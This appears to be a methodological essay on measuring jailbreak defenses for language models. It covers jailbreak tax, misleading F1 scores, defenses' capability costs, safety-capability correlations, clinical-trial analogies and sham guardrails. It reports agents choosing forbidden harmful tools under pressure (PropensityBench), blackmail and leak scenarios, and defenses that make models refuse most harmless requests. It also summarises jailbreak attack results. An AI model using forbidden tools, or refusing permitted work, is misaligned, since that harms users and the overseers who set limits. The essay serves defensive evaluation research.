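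A high jailbreak tax acts as an accidental defense, because an attacker who gets past the refusal receives bad help. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the tax was smaller for larger Llama models, but later evidence from stronger models suggests that it shrinks as capability grows. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. They advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

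A smaller tax is therefore one way that a stronger model can raise the harm per success, even as it lowers attack success.

### A constant answer that scores well

A safety test can also reward a system that makes no distinctions. In R-Judge, another benchmark in the audit by Wang and colleagues, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe, which is similar to a filter's job. The version they used has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe.

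R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Now consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If p is the share of records that are unsafe, its precision is p, because that is how often its constant answer is right. Substituting these values gives

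F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe but scored only 0.702. If 90% of the records were unsafe, labeling every record unsafe would score 0.947.

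F1 has this weakness because it gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. Balanced accuracy does, since it averages the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records cleared. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record but clears no safe ones, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. o3-mini scored 0.76. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 and cleared only 4% of the safe records, so it behaved almost like the program that always answers "unsafe".

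### What defenses cost in general performance

A defense can make a model refuse harmless requests, and it can also make the model worse at the tasks it accepts. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, testing seven defenses on a selection of seven models. They measured task performance with 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They measured over-refusal with 500 requests that sound harmful but mostly are not, such as how to kill a mosquito.

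Two defenses based on safety prompts cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2% and 3%. One of them also made the model refuse 91% of the harmless-sounding requests. This defense shows the model an example of a harmful request and a refusal, and Llama 2 was refusing the example instead of answering the user.

The same kind of defense raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to between 80% and 82%. Its reasoning became 34% longer on average, which Mai and colleagues suggest may explain the improvement. If so, the safety text also prompted more careful thought, which could account for some of its effect on attack success.

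Accuracy alone can hide a serious loss or give a false impression of greater capability. One fine-tuning defense, CST, lowered Llama 3's accuracy only from 66% to 62%, but raised its refusals of harmless-sounding requests from 19% to 95%. The original model already resisted more than 95% of the attacks, and CST made its resistance slightly worse. Another fine-tuning defense, SafeUnlearn, raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 18% to 50% by teaching it to answer in the format that the marking program required, not by adding to its knowledge.

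Mai and colleagues use a geometric mean to combine accuracy, resistance to attack and willingness to answer harmless requests into one index. SafeUnlearn scored 0.65, compared with 0.63 for using no defense. That small advantage is little help in deciding whether to use SafeUnlearn, which made the Mistral model refuse six times as many harmless-sounding requests. An index lets better formatting offset worse over-refusal, a trade few users would accept.

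Defenses do not always cause large losses in capability. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defenses on a Qwen model, using a small version of MMLU. Six, including the paper's own, left the estimated score between 0.65 and 0.69, close to the undefended model's 0.67. Retokenization, which breaks words into smaller fragments, lowered it to 0.51, and SafeDecoding, which changes the probabilities of the model's next words, to 0.37.

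The defenses that reduced capability more were not safer, so a loss of capability is not a sign that a defense is strong. Averaged over five attacks, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time with SafeDecoding and 5% with Self-Examination, which prompts the model to check for harmful content and barely affected the exam score.

How much capability a defense removes can also depend on how a developer tunes it. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.5% on school mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning, and 6.9% of its replies to harmful questions were judged harmful. The safest SafeLoRA setting reduced harmful replies to 2.5% but lowered accuracy to 49.7%. Another setting reduced harmful replies to 3.2% and kept accuracy at 67.8%. A report that gave only harmfulness rates would make the first setting look better, even though it was 18 points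 less accurate than the second and produced only 0.7 percentage points fewer harmful replies.

### Outcomes to report separately

A test of a jailbreak defense needs to distinguish at least four outcomes for harmful requests. The system may decline or respond safely in some other way, give usable harmful help, try to help but fail, or produce output the judge cannot interpret. The invented figures below show two defenses with the same attack success rate.

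| Outcome of 100 harmful attempts | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or other safe response | 80 | 30 |
| Usable harmful help | 14 | 14 |
| Failed attempt to help | 4 | 40 |
| Output that the judge cannot interpret | 2 | 16 |

The test also needs separate counts of good answers, refusals and failures on harmless requests. If Defense B also fails on many harmless tasks of similar difficulty, it has probably damaged the model in general. If it succeeds on them, the attacks may be causing the confusion, as in the jailbreak tax. If Defense A refuses most harmless requests too, its 80 safe responses are poor evidence that it can recognize harm.

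The difference between the two defenses would matter most after a model upgrade. If a better model turned every failed attempt into usable help and nothing else changed, attack success would rise from 14% to 18% with Defense A and to 54% with Defense B.

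## How closely do safety scores follow general capability across models?

Comparing many models can help show whether a safety score partly measures capability. If the most capable models nearly always have the best safety scores, switching to a more capable model will probably raise the score without any new safety work. Ren and colleagues made this comparison for many safety benchmarks in 2024, and other researchers have since made similar comparisons with newer models. For jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and safety scores has mostly been weak, and it was positive in some groups of models and negative in others.

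### How the 2024 study worked

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Then they rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

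The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The weights make up the first principal component, PC₁. Model i's capability score is

(B · PC₁)ᵢ,

which means multiplying each of its rescaled results by that benchmark's weight and adding them up. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a single number summarized them fairly well. adamk, one of the researchers, expected that a plain average of the benchmarks would lead to very similar conclusions.

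Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by safety and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

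### What it found

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means a ρ of 0.822. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. For jailbreaks, they counted the attacks that failed.

| Safety benchmark | What raises the score | Correlation with capability |
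|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% |
| TAP (jailbreaks refined by a language model) | Resisting the attacks | −42.8% |
| GCG (character strings found by a search program) | Resisting the attacks | −28.4% |
| WMDP, biology | Knowing less that could help make weapons | −87.5% |
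| WMDP, chemistry | Knowing less that could help make weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowing less that could help attack computers | −86.0% |

These figures are dated, since they describe models available in mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. In that generation, a developer could expect to raise an ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. The WMDP correlations are negative almost by design, because the benchmark measures knowledge of hazardous subjects and counts less knowledge as safer. A model that learns more biology will therefore usually look less safe, whether or not it would share that knowledge with an attacker.

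On the three jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting attacks. AdvGLUE also involves attacks, in the form of typos, paraphrases and similar disturbances added to ordinary language questions, but more capable models tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 65.5%. The correlation was 61.7% for the corresponding questions without the disturbances, so AdvGLUE was still largely measuring how well models understood language.

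Ren and colleagues' analysis of calibration shows in detail how capability can get into a score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For a model that is right a share p of the time and always states the same confidence c, it equals

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

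The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 80% confidence is less well calibrated but has a better (lower) score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

Across chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone. The Brier score can still help compare calibration methods on a single model, because the second term stays the same as long as accuracy does. Similarly, a safety score that is misleading for comparing models may work well for testing a defense on one model.

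### Correlation or slope?

A correlation describes how consistently safety rises with capability, but not by how many points. A diagram in the 2024 paper warned about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope. When adamk and colleagues presented the work on LessWrong, a commenter called nostalgebraist objected that the methods section never mentioned slope. If it meant the slope of a regression line, it added little to the correlation, because for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r,

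slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores).

nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much the safety scores vary, or using the slope alone, since a developer can pass off capability as safety only if the score rises a lot with capability. adamk replied that the team had focused on correlations to have a standard measure for every benchmark, but agreed that variance was a more natural way to make the point. If safety scores hardly differ between models, a method aimed at safety can usually move them much further than a capability gain would, even when the correlation is high.

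The slope matters more than the correlation for judging a defense. In the invented example from earlier sections, attack success fell from 40% to 14%, so the share of attacks that failed rose by 26 points. Suppose capability and safety have a correlation of 0.9 on each of two benchmarks, but models' safety scores run from 58 to 62 on one and from 30 to 90 on the other. Switching between these models could explain all of a 26-point gain on the second benchmark, but not on the first. Spearman's correlation is even less informative here, because it uses only the models' ranks and ignores the size of the differences between them.

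### Newer evidence

The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues included a separate jailbreak test. They put 50 forbidden requests into each of three published jailbreak templates and measured how safely models responded. Each model's capability score was the average of its standardized MMLU and GPQA results. Across 21 models from 2024–25, capability and jailbreak safety had a rank correlation of only +0.08.

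After the researchers added 20 more models, the correlation was +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The interval for the change in correlation ran from −0.14 to +0.69, so the apparent increase could be due to which models happened to be in each group.

The capability score had a correlation of +0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks on 20 of the first 21 models, so the weak result on those 21 was not because the score was meaningless. But models with similar capability differed widely in safety. In the larger group, the more capable models had jailbreak safety scores from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

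Much of this variation was between developers. Within developers, the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was +0.64 for OpenAI (eight models) and +0.67 for Anthropic (five), but −0.40 for each of Google, Meta and Mistral (four each). With four models, the possible values of a rank correlation are 0.2 apart, so each of the last three figures is weak evidence on its own. Still, the overall correlation of +0.34 may combine quite different relationships for different developers.

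Wang and colleagues also used partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores are related after accounting for a third. They replaced each score with its rank and used the capability ranks to predict the ranks on each of the two safety tests. They then subtracted the predicted ranks from the actual ranks and correlated the differences for the two tests. A positive correlation means that models that do better than predicted on one test tend to do so on the other.

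Jailbreak safety and safety on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks, had a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. The two tests therefore seem to share something that exam-style knowledge does not explain, which is plausible because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. This correlation is not evidence that either test measures safety in general. AgentHarm safety had no clear partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (+0.13).

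*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful choices that agents make without an attacker. For each task, the agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The permitted tool always returned an error, while messages increasingly pressured the agent to finish. Choosing the forbidden tool took little skill, so the test depended less on ability than most agent benchmarks do. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of scenarios and OpenAI's o3 in 10.5%.

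Across 12 models, safety was only weakly related to capability as measured by LMArena ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this figure relates capability to safety or to harmful choices, so it is unclear whether higher-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe.

### The same models in ten languages

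Comparing a model with itself removes many of the differences between developers. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to this by attacking ten leading models with 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, written in that country's main language. They also gave the models the same 500 exam questions in all ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, exam accuracy and attack success had a Pearson correlation of −0.47, so attacks tended to succeed less often where accuracy was higher.

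That figure includes large differences between models. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3, which also differ in their safety training. To set such differences aside, an analyst can remove each model's and each language's average:

adjusted value = value − model's average − language's average + overall average.

For example, attacks on GPT-5.4 in Korean succeeded 45.3% of the time. The averages were 47.1% for GPT-5.4, 52.8% for Korean and 44.8% overall, so the adjusted value is

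45.3 − 47.1 − 52.8 + 44.8 = −9.8.

GPT-5.4 therefore did 9.8 points better in Korean than its own average and the average for Korean would suggest.

Once Choi and colleagues removed the averages from both accuracy and attack success, the correlation shrank from −0.47 to −0.03. A model was not noticeably easier to jailbreak in the languages where it did unusually badly on the exam. However, average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, so the test could easily have missed the effect of a larger gap in ability.

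Including many weak models in a comparison can make greater capability appear to reduce safety. In the same study, Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries. Attacks in French succeeded only 8.0% of the time against CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, which is a lower rate than for eight of the ten leading models. But 62.9% of CroissantLLM's replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Weak models may partly explain the negative jailbreak correlations in 2024, when the models included some with as few as half a billion parameters.

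### Small groups, related models and poor measures

Correlations based on a few models are unstable. Early in their audit, Wang and colleagues had seven models with scores on both AgentHarm and R-Judge. AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model recognized as safe, which suggested that models better at one were worse at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

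A few unusual models can also account for most of a correlation. Across the ten leading models in XL-SafetyBench, the correlation between attack success and cultural sensitivity (how often a model detected a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request) was −0.74. Without the three models whose parameters are public, the correlation was −0.27.

The PropensityBench result has a similar weakness. With 12 independent models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction. The models also weren't independent, since they came from only five developers and four were from OpenAI. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so each additional one provides less new information than a model from another developer. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers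 instead of single models. Their interval for the partial correlation of +0.72 ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

Another commenter on LessWrong, shash42, pointed out that researchers could make a benchmark look less dependent on capability by including more models with strong safety training. adamk replied that the method makes most sense for models built with the same mix of training techniques. Limiting the comparison to such models would make it fairer but leave fewer models to compare.

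A poor measure of capability can hide a relationship between safety and capability, or leave an adjustment for capability incomplete. MMLU and GPQA mainly test knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, and Wang and colleagues warn that they do not cover planning or tool use. They can also miss gains in instruction following. GPQA missed such a gain after OpenAI trained a model on simple rules, so an adjustment based on GPQA would have counted that model's capability as unchanged.

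The correlation with capability also depends on how a tester scores safety. Using the same models' answers to the same R-Judge records, the F1 score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe had a correlation of only +0.16.

### Safety beyond what capability predicts

Some researchers compare a model's score with the score that its capability would predict. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues applied this idea to programs that label images. Such programs often lose accuracy on images that differ from their training data, but those with higher accuracy on the standard test usually do better on the new images as well. The researchers took models without any special robustness method and fitted a baseline, β, that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy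 on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is

accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the standard images).

For jailbreaks, the equivalent is the observed safety score minus the score predicted from capability (the residual). In the invented example, the share of attacks that failed rose from 60% to 86%. Suppose a line fitted to models without the new component predicts 60% for the old model and 80% for the stronger one. The new system's residual is then 86 − 80 = 6 points. The model upgrade would ordinarily add 20 of the 26 points, and the other 6 are beyond what capability predicts.

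The 6-point residual equals the component's effect only if the stronger model would lie exactly on the line without the component. The table shows four cases that all give an observed score of 86 and a residual of 6.

| Stronger model's score without the component | Distance from the line | Component effect |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | −18 | +24 |
| 80 | 0 | +6 |
| 86 | +6 | 0 |
| 90 | +10 | −4 |

Distances like these would not be surprising. In the 2026 audit, the more capable models' jailbreak safety scores spanned 54 points on a 100-point scale, so a model could easily be 6 points above the line because of its developer's earlier safety training.

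The line is also harder to fit for chatbots than for image classifiers. Nearly every commercial chatbot has had safety training, and the more capable ones may have had more of it. If so, some of the benefit of safety training would be counted as an effect of capability, and the line would predict too high a score for a strong model.

Taori and colleagues warn that effective robustness alone does not make a method useful. Suppose a defense damages a model so that its predicted safety falls from 80 to 65, while its actual safety falls from 80 to 72. Its residual is now +7, although it resists fewer attacks than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that the method causes, and say that a useful method should improve both. None of the models they tested had large values for both. Relative robustness is closer to a component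 effect because it compares a model with and without the method.

### Why a low correlation does not clear a defense

A high correlation across models does not prove that capability caused a particular defense's gain. If a team adds a filter of banned phrases and leaves the model unchanged, the model's capability cannot explain the improvement, even if benchmark scores closely follow capability across models.

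A low correlation does not rule capability out either. Consider six invented models from two developers, none of which has the new safety component.

| Developer | A | A | A | B | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety score | 80 | 85 | 90 | 79 | 84 | 89 |

Within each developer's models, safety scores rise by 5 points with every step up in capability. But developer B's safety scores start lower, so the rank correlation across all six models is only 0.2. A team that moved from developer A's weakest model to its strongest while adding a useless component would still gain 10 points. It could then cite the low correlation as evidence that capability didn't cause the gain.

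Capability and safety scores can also show little correlation on average because opposing effects cancel out. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a disguised harmful request, but also better at following the complicated instructions in another kind of attack. A team that tested mostly with disguised requests would still get a higher safety score from a stronger model.

Some parts of a defense may not affect the model's MMLU score. For example, if a defense calls the same model a second time to check each reply, the score stays the same, so a correlation with MMLU can't show how much the extra call contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to test the model with a second call that has no safety instructions.

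## How do clinical trials separate a treatment from what comes with it?

Medical researchers have long had to separate the effects of a treatment from those of the extra care, attention and expectation that come with it. Most of their methods have a counterpart in tests of jailbreak defenses. For example, a second model call without safety instructions would serve the same purpose as a placebo.

### Why randomization is not enough

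A randomized trial assigns patients to groups by chance. This gives the groups the same prognosis on average before treatment starts, as Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical research. But it does not keep the groups alike afterwards. If doctors see patients on a new drug every day and the other patients once a week, the extra visits may catch complications early, so the first group could do better even if the drug did nothing. The extra visits are a co-intervention, a further treatment that only one group receives.

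Reviewers check for such problems with a questionnaire from *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019). It covers five sources of bias: randomization, deviations from the intended treatments, missing outcomes, measurement of outcomes, and selective reporting. Co-interventions come under deviations, but frequent visits, for example, would not bias the trial if they were an intended part of the new treatment.

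What counts as part of the treatment also depends on the researchers' question. Metapsy's *Deviations from intended interventions*, a guide for reviewers of psychotherapy trials, describes therapy patients who can get antidepressants more easily than the control group can. If therapy also makes antidepressants easier to get outside the trial, their effect is part of the effect of being offered therapy. But they still make it harder to measure the effect of the therapy sessions themselves.

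In the 40%-to-14% example, the stronger model is a co-intervention. The test itself can also introduce one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a text filter. When the filter read the disguised attacks as an attacker would send them, it produced 41–45% of the system's refusals, and the model behind it produced the rest. When the test gave the filter the plain request behind each disguise, which no filter in real use would have, the filter's share of refusals rose to 99% and attack success fell to 1%.

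Reviewers using RoB 2 also check whether researchers analyzed all patients in their randomly assigned groups, including those who stopped treatment. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. Testers of defenses should likewise include attacks in a guardrail's results even when the guardrail fails to run. Suppose a filter times out on 10 of 100 attacks, and 8 of those 10 succeed, along with 9 of the other 90. The attack success rate is 17%, but a tester who leaves out the timeouts would report 10%.

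### How researchers keep the groups alike

Blinding keeps people from knowing who received which treatment, so that the knowledge cannot change how they behave. A placebo, such as a pill without the drug, makes this possible. Patients can sometimes guess their group from side effects, so some trials use an active placebo that causes similar ones. The surgical equivalent of a placebo is a sham operation, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the repair.

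The people who measure the outcome may need blinding too. Higgins and colleagues imagine a drug that causes headaches. Doctors order more brain scans for patients who take it and so find more symptomless tumors, although the drug causes none.

Psychotherapy has no obvious equivalent of a dummy pill, so researchers can use an attention control, in which patients spend the same amount of time with a sympathetic person who does not use the technique under study. In an add-on trial, both groups receive the same background care and only one also receives the new treatment. A dismantling study compares a complete treatment with versions that lack one or more parts. *Are the parts as good as the whole* explains that if the missing part is an active ingredient, patients who go without it should do worse.

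| Clinical method | What it keeps equal | Counterpart for a jailbreak defense |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessment | How the outcome is judged | Hide each system's name from the judge and give all stock refusals the same wording |
| Placebo or sham | The procedure | Keep the calls and prompt format, but replace the safety content |
| Attention control | Time and contact | Have the model reason for as long about a neutral task |
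| Add-on trial | Background care | Use the same model, safety training and other filters, with and without the component |
| Dismantling study | Everything except the missing part | Compare the complete defense with versions that lack a part |

An add-on test measures the component's effect on one particular model. Measuring how the effects of the component and the model upgrade combine requires a factorial test.

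### Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early goal-directed therapy treats it with a six-hour package of emergency care. Doctors give fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reaches a target, then give drugs to bring blood pressure into range. If the blood returning to the heart still carries too little oxygen, they add transfusions or drugs that strengthen the heartbeat.

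Rivers, Nguyen and colleagues (2001), in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock*, randomized 263 patients at one American emergency department to this package or to standard care. In the package group, 30.5% died in the hospital, compared with 46.5% in the standard-care group. The clinicians who took over after the first six hours did not know which care a patient had received. According to *Advanced Hemodynamic Management in Patients with Septic Shock*, over 94% of both groups promptly received suitable antibiotics, so antibiotics cannot explain the gap. But patients in the package group received about 1.5 liters more fluid, and far more of them received heart-strengthening drugs. The 16-point difference was the total effect of the package, and the trial could not show which parts had saved lives.

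The package became part of international guidelines, and three larger trials later tested it again: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* (Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues, 2016) compares the results of these three trials with those from 2001.

| Trial | Patients | Hospitals | Deaths in hospital, package | Deaths in hospital, usual care | Extra fluid with the package by hour six |
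|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 263 | 1 | 30.5% | 46.5% | 1,482 mL |
| ProCESS | 1,341 | 31 | 21.0% | 18.9% | 697 mL |
| ARISE | 1,600 | 51 | 14.5% | 15.7% | 175 mL |
| ProMISe | 1,260 | 56 | 25.6% | 24.6% | 229 mL |

None of the three later trials showed that the package saved lives. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* describes a pooled analysis of 3,723 patients that did not show it either.

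A third group in ProCESS received a simpler protocol with less invasive monitoring. *Microcirculatory perfusion disturbances in septic shock* explains that a study team delivered both protocols, while the hospital's ordinary clinicians delivered usual care. Comparing the two protocols therefore holds the attention of a dedicated team roughly constant, much as an attention control would. In the simpler group, 18.2% of patients died, so the elaborate targets showed no advantage over the simpler protocol either.

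Nguyen and colleagues argue that by the time of the later trials, usual care already included much of the package. Rivers is one of them, so they were partly defending their own trial. The hospital had no sepsis protocol when the 2001 trial began, whereas the later trials started after international guidelines had spread. Patients in the later trials had usually received fluids, and often antibiotics, before they enrolled. More than half of the usual-care patients had a catheter in a central vein, which the package requires. The shrinking difference in fluids also fits this argument.

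But the later trials also had more patients with a blood lactate level below 4 mmol/L, which suggests milder illness (35–54%, compared with 21% in 2001). Nguyen and colleagues also list many other changes that may have reduced deaths over the same period, such as ultrasound and rapid-response teams. The later trials are good evidence that the full package added little to the care of their time. We can't tell from them whether its parts had already spread into usual care or had never done much, because death rates in the two groups would be similar either way. To find out, doctors would have to give some patients the care of the 1990s, which would be unethical.

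Developers of AI models similarly build defenses into new models through training. A safety prompt that worked on an older model may have no effect on a new one whose training included the same attacks. Unlike the doctors, a tester can go back and run the old model again, if it is still available. If the prompt still lowers attack success on the old model under controlled conditions, the new model's training probably already provides the same benefit. If it does not, something else probably caused the original improvement.

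### Taking cognitive therapy apart

Cognitive therapy for depression also combines several parts. One is behavioral activation, in which patients plan and carry out more rewarding activities. Patients also learn to question their automatic negative thoughts, and later the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts. According to the theory underlying the therapy, much of the benefit came from changes in thinking.

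Neil Jacobson and colleagues tested that theory in a 1996 dismantling study. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to behavioral activation alone, activation plus work on automatic thoughts, or the complete therapy. The same four experienced therapists delivered all three, so differences in skill between therapists could not favor one version. Although the therapists favored the complete therapy, it did no better than either shorter version at the end of treatment or six months later. Gortner, Gollan and colleagues followed 137 participants for two years and, in *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* (1998), again found that the complete therapy had no advantage in preventing relapse.

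The study weakened the case that the cognitive parts are necessary, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 50 patients in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations,

so a 95% interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations either way. A benefit of 0.3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the Components of Treatment for Depression*, argues that the results do not necessarily show that behavioral activation is the essential ingredient. The design supports this caution because all three groups received activation, so the study could not show how well the cognitive work does alone. All three groups also spent time with a therapist, and without an attention control the study could not show how much of the improvement came from that contact.

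*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) used similar controls on AI agents. Its system checks the results an agent gets from its software tools. When a result looks wrong, the system adds a warning that explains the problem and lists other tools to try. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate tests, a generic caution worked as well as the specific explanation, but removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, and putting it back restored it. A guardrail's detailed explanation of a policy violation might also be unnecessary, although this system was not a jailbreak defense.

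### Explanatory and pragmatic comparisons

The choice of control depends on whether a trial is explanatory or pragmatic, meaning that it is designed to guide a practical decision. Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch introduced these terms in 1967, as the James Lind Library's *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* recounts.

One of their examples was a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a tumor more sensitive to it. The researchers must decide whether patients in the other group should start radiotherapy at once or also wait 30 days. A doctor choosing between the two treatments needs a comparison with patients who start at once, because nobody would make a patient wait for no reason. A researcher who wants to know whether the drug sensitizes tumors needs a comparison with patients who also wait, because otherwise the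 trial can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the delay.

A guardrail adds calls and computation, just as the drug adds a delay. A company deciding whether to install the guardrail should compare it with the system the company would otherwise run, which would not include a pointless extra call. The test should use ordinary settings and realistic traffic. A researcher who claims that the guardrail's safety policy causes the safety gain needs a control that makes the same extra calls without the policy.

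### Building a sham guardrail

A sham guardrail is a control that uses the same model, calls and computation as the defense but has no safety content. For example, a guardrail might call one model twice. In the first call, the model reads the user's request and a 600-word safety policy, then writes an analysis of up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) on how the policy applies. In the second call, it reads the request and the analysis, then writes the reply.

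The sham replaces the policy with a 600-word guide to spelling and units of measurement. The guide has the same number of headings, rules and examples as the policy, and the model has the same 500 tokens to analyze how the guide applies to the request. Everything else stays the same, including the second call, the model's settings and the instructions on how to use the analysis.

The tester runs the same attacks against the model alone, the model with the sham and the model with the real guardrail. Let A₀, Aₛ and Aᵣ be the three attack success rates. Then

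A₀ − Aᵣ = (A₀ − Aₛ) + (Aₛ − Aᵣ).

Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time with no guardrail, 24% with the sham and 14% with the real guardrail. The real guardrail lowers attack success by 16 points. The sham accounts for 6 of those points, perhaps because the model reads the request twice, and replacing the spelling guide with the safety policy accounts for the other 10.

An equal token limit does not guarantee equal computation. A model might write 450 tokens about the policy and only 150 about spelling, so the tester should record how many tokens the model uses and choose a neutral task that takes as much work. Correcting for the shortfall afterwards would be difficult, because a sham with a third of the tokens could do better or worse than one with the full amount. In some tests by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned longer, and succeeded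 less often only once it reasoned much longer.

This design does not suit a filter that can only block a request or let it through, because a sham filter that never blocked anything would leave the replies unchanged, however much computation it used. A more useful control is to ask the same model, without the detailed policy, whether the request is harmful. That question has some safety content, so this control is not a sham, but comparing it with the full filter shows whether the detailed policy improves on the model's own judgment.

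### How a sham can fail

A sugar pill contains nothing that should affect the disease, but any text that a language model reads can change its reply, so a sham guardrail can itself weaken or protect the model. Suppose that attacks succeed 30% of the time both with no guardrail and with the real one, but a distracting sham raises the rate to 36%. If the real guardrail were compared only with the sham, it would appear to lower the attack success rate by 6 percentage points, even though it gives no protection. A sham that accidentally protected the model would hide a real benefit. Including a group with no guardrail makes both errors easier to see.

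*Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example of disruption in models that decide whether to act or abstain. Cutting a model's reasoning short changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The paper attributes much of the change to the disrupted format. A tester who used such filler as a sham might mistake the effect of the disruption for the effect of missing safety content. Running harmless tasks with the sham in place would help detect this, because a sham that confuses the model should lower performance on those too.

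A sham can also protect a model unintentionally. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) put neutral example conversations before harmful requests to a small Llama model, and attack success fell from 3.3% to 2.8%. The drop was small, but across 25 versions of the control the rate ranged from 0.6% to 9.1%. A tester who used only one neutral text could by chance pick an unusually safe or unsafe one, so it is better to use several shams.

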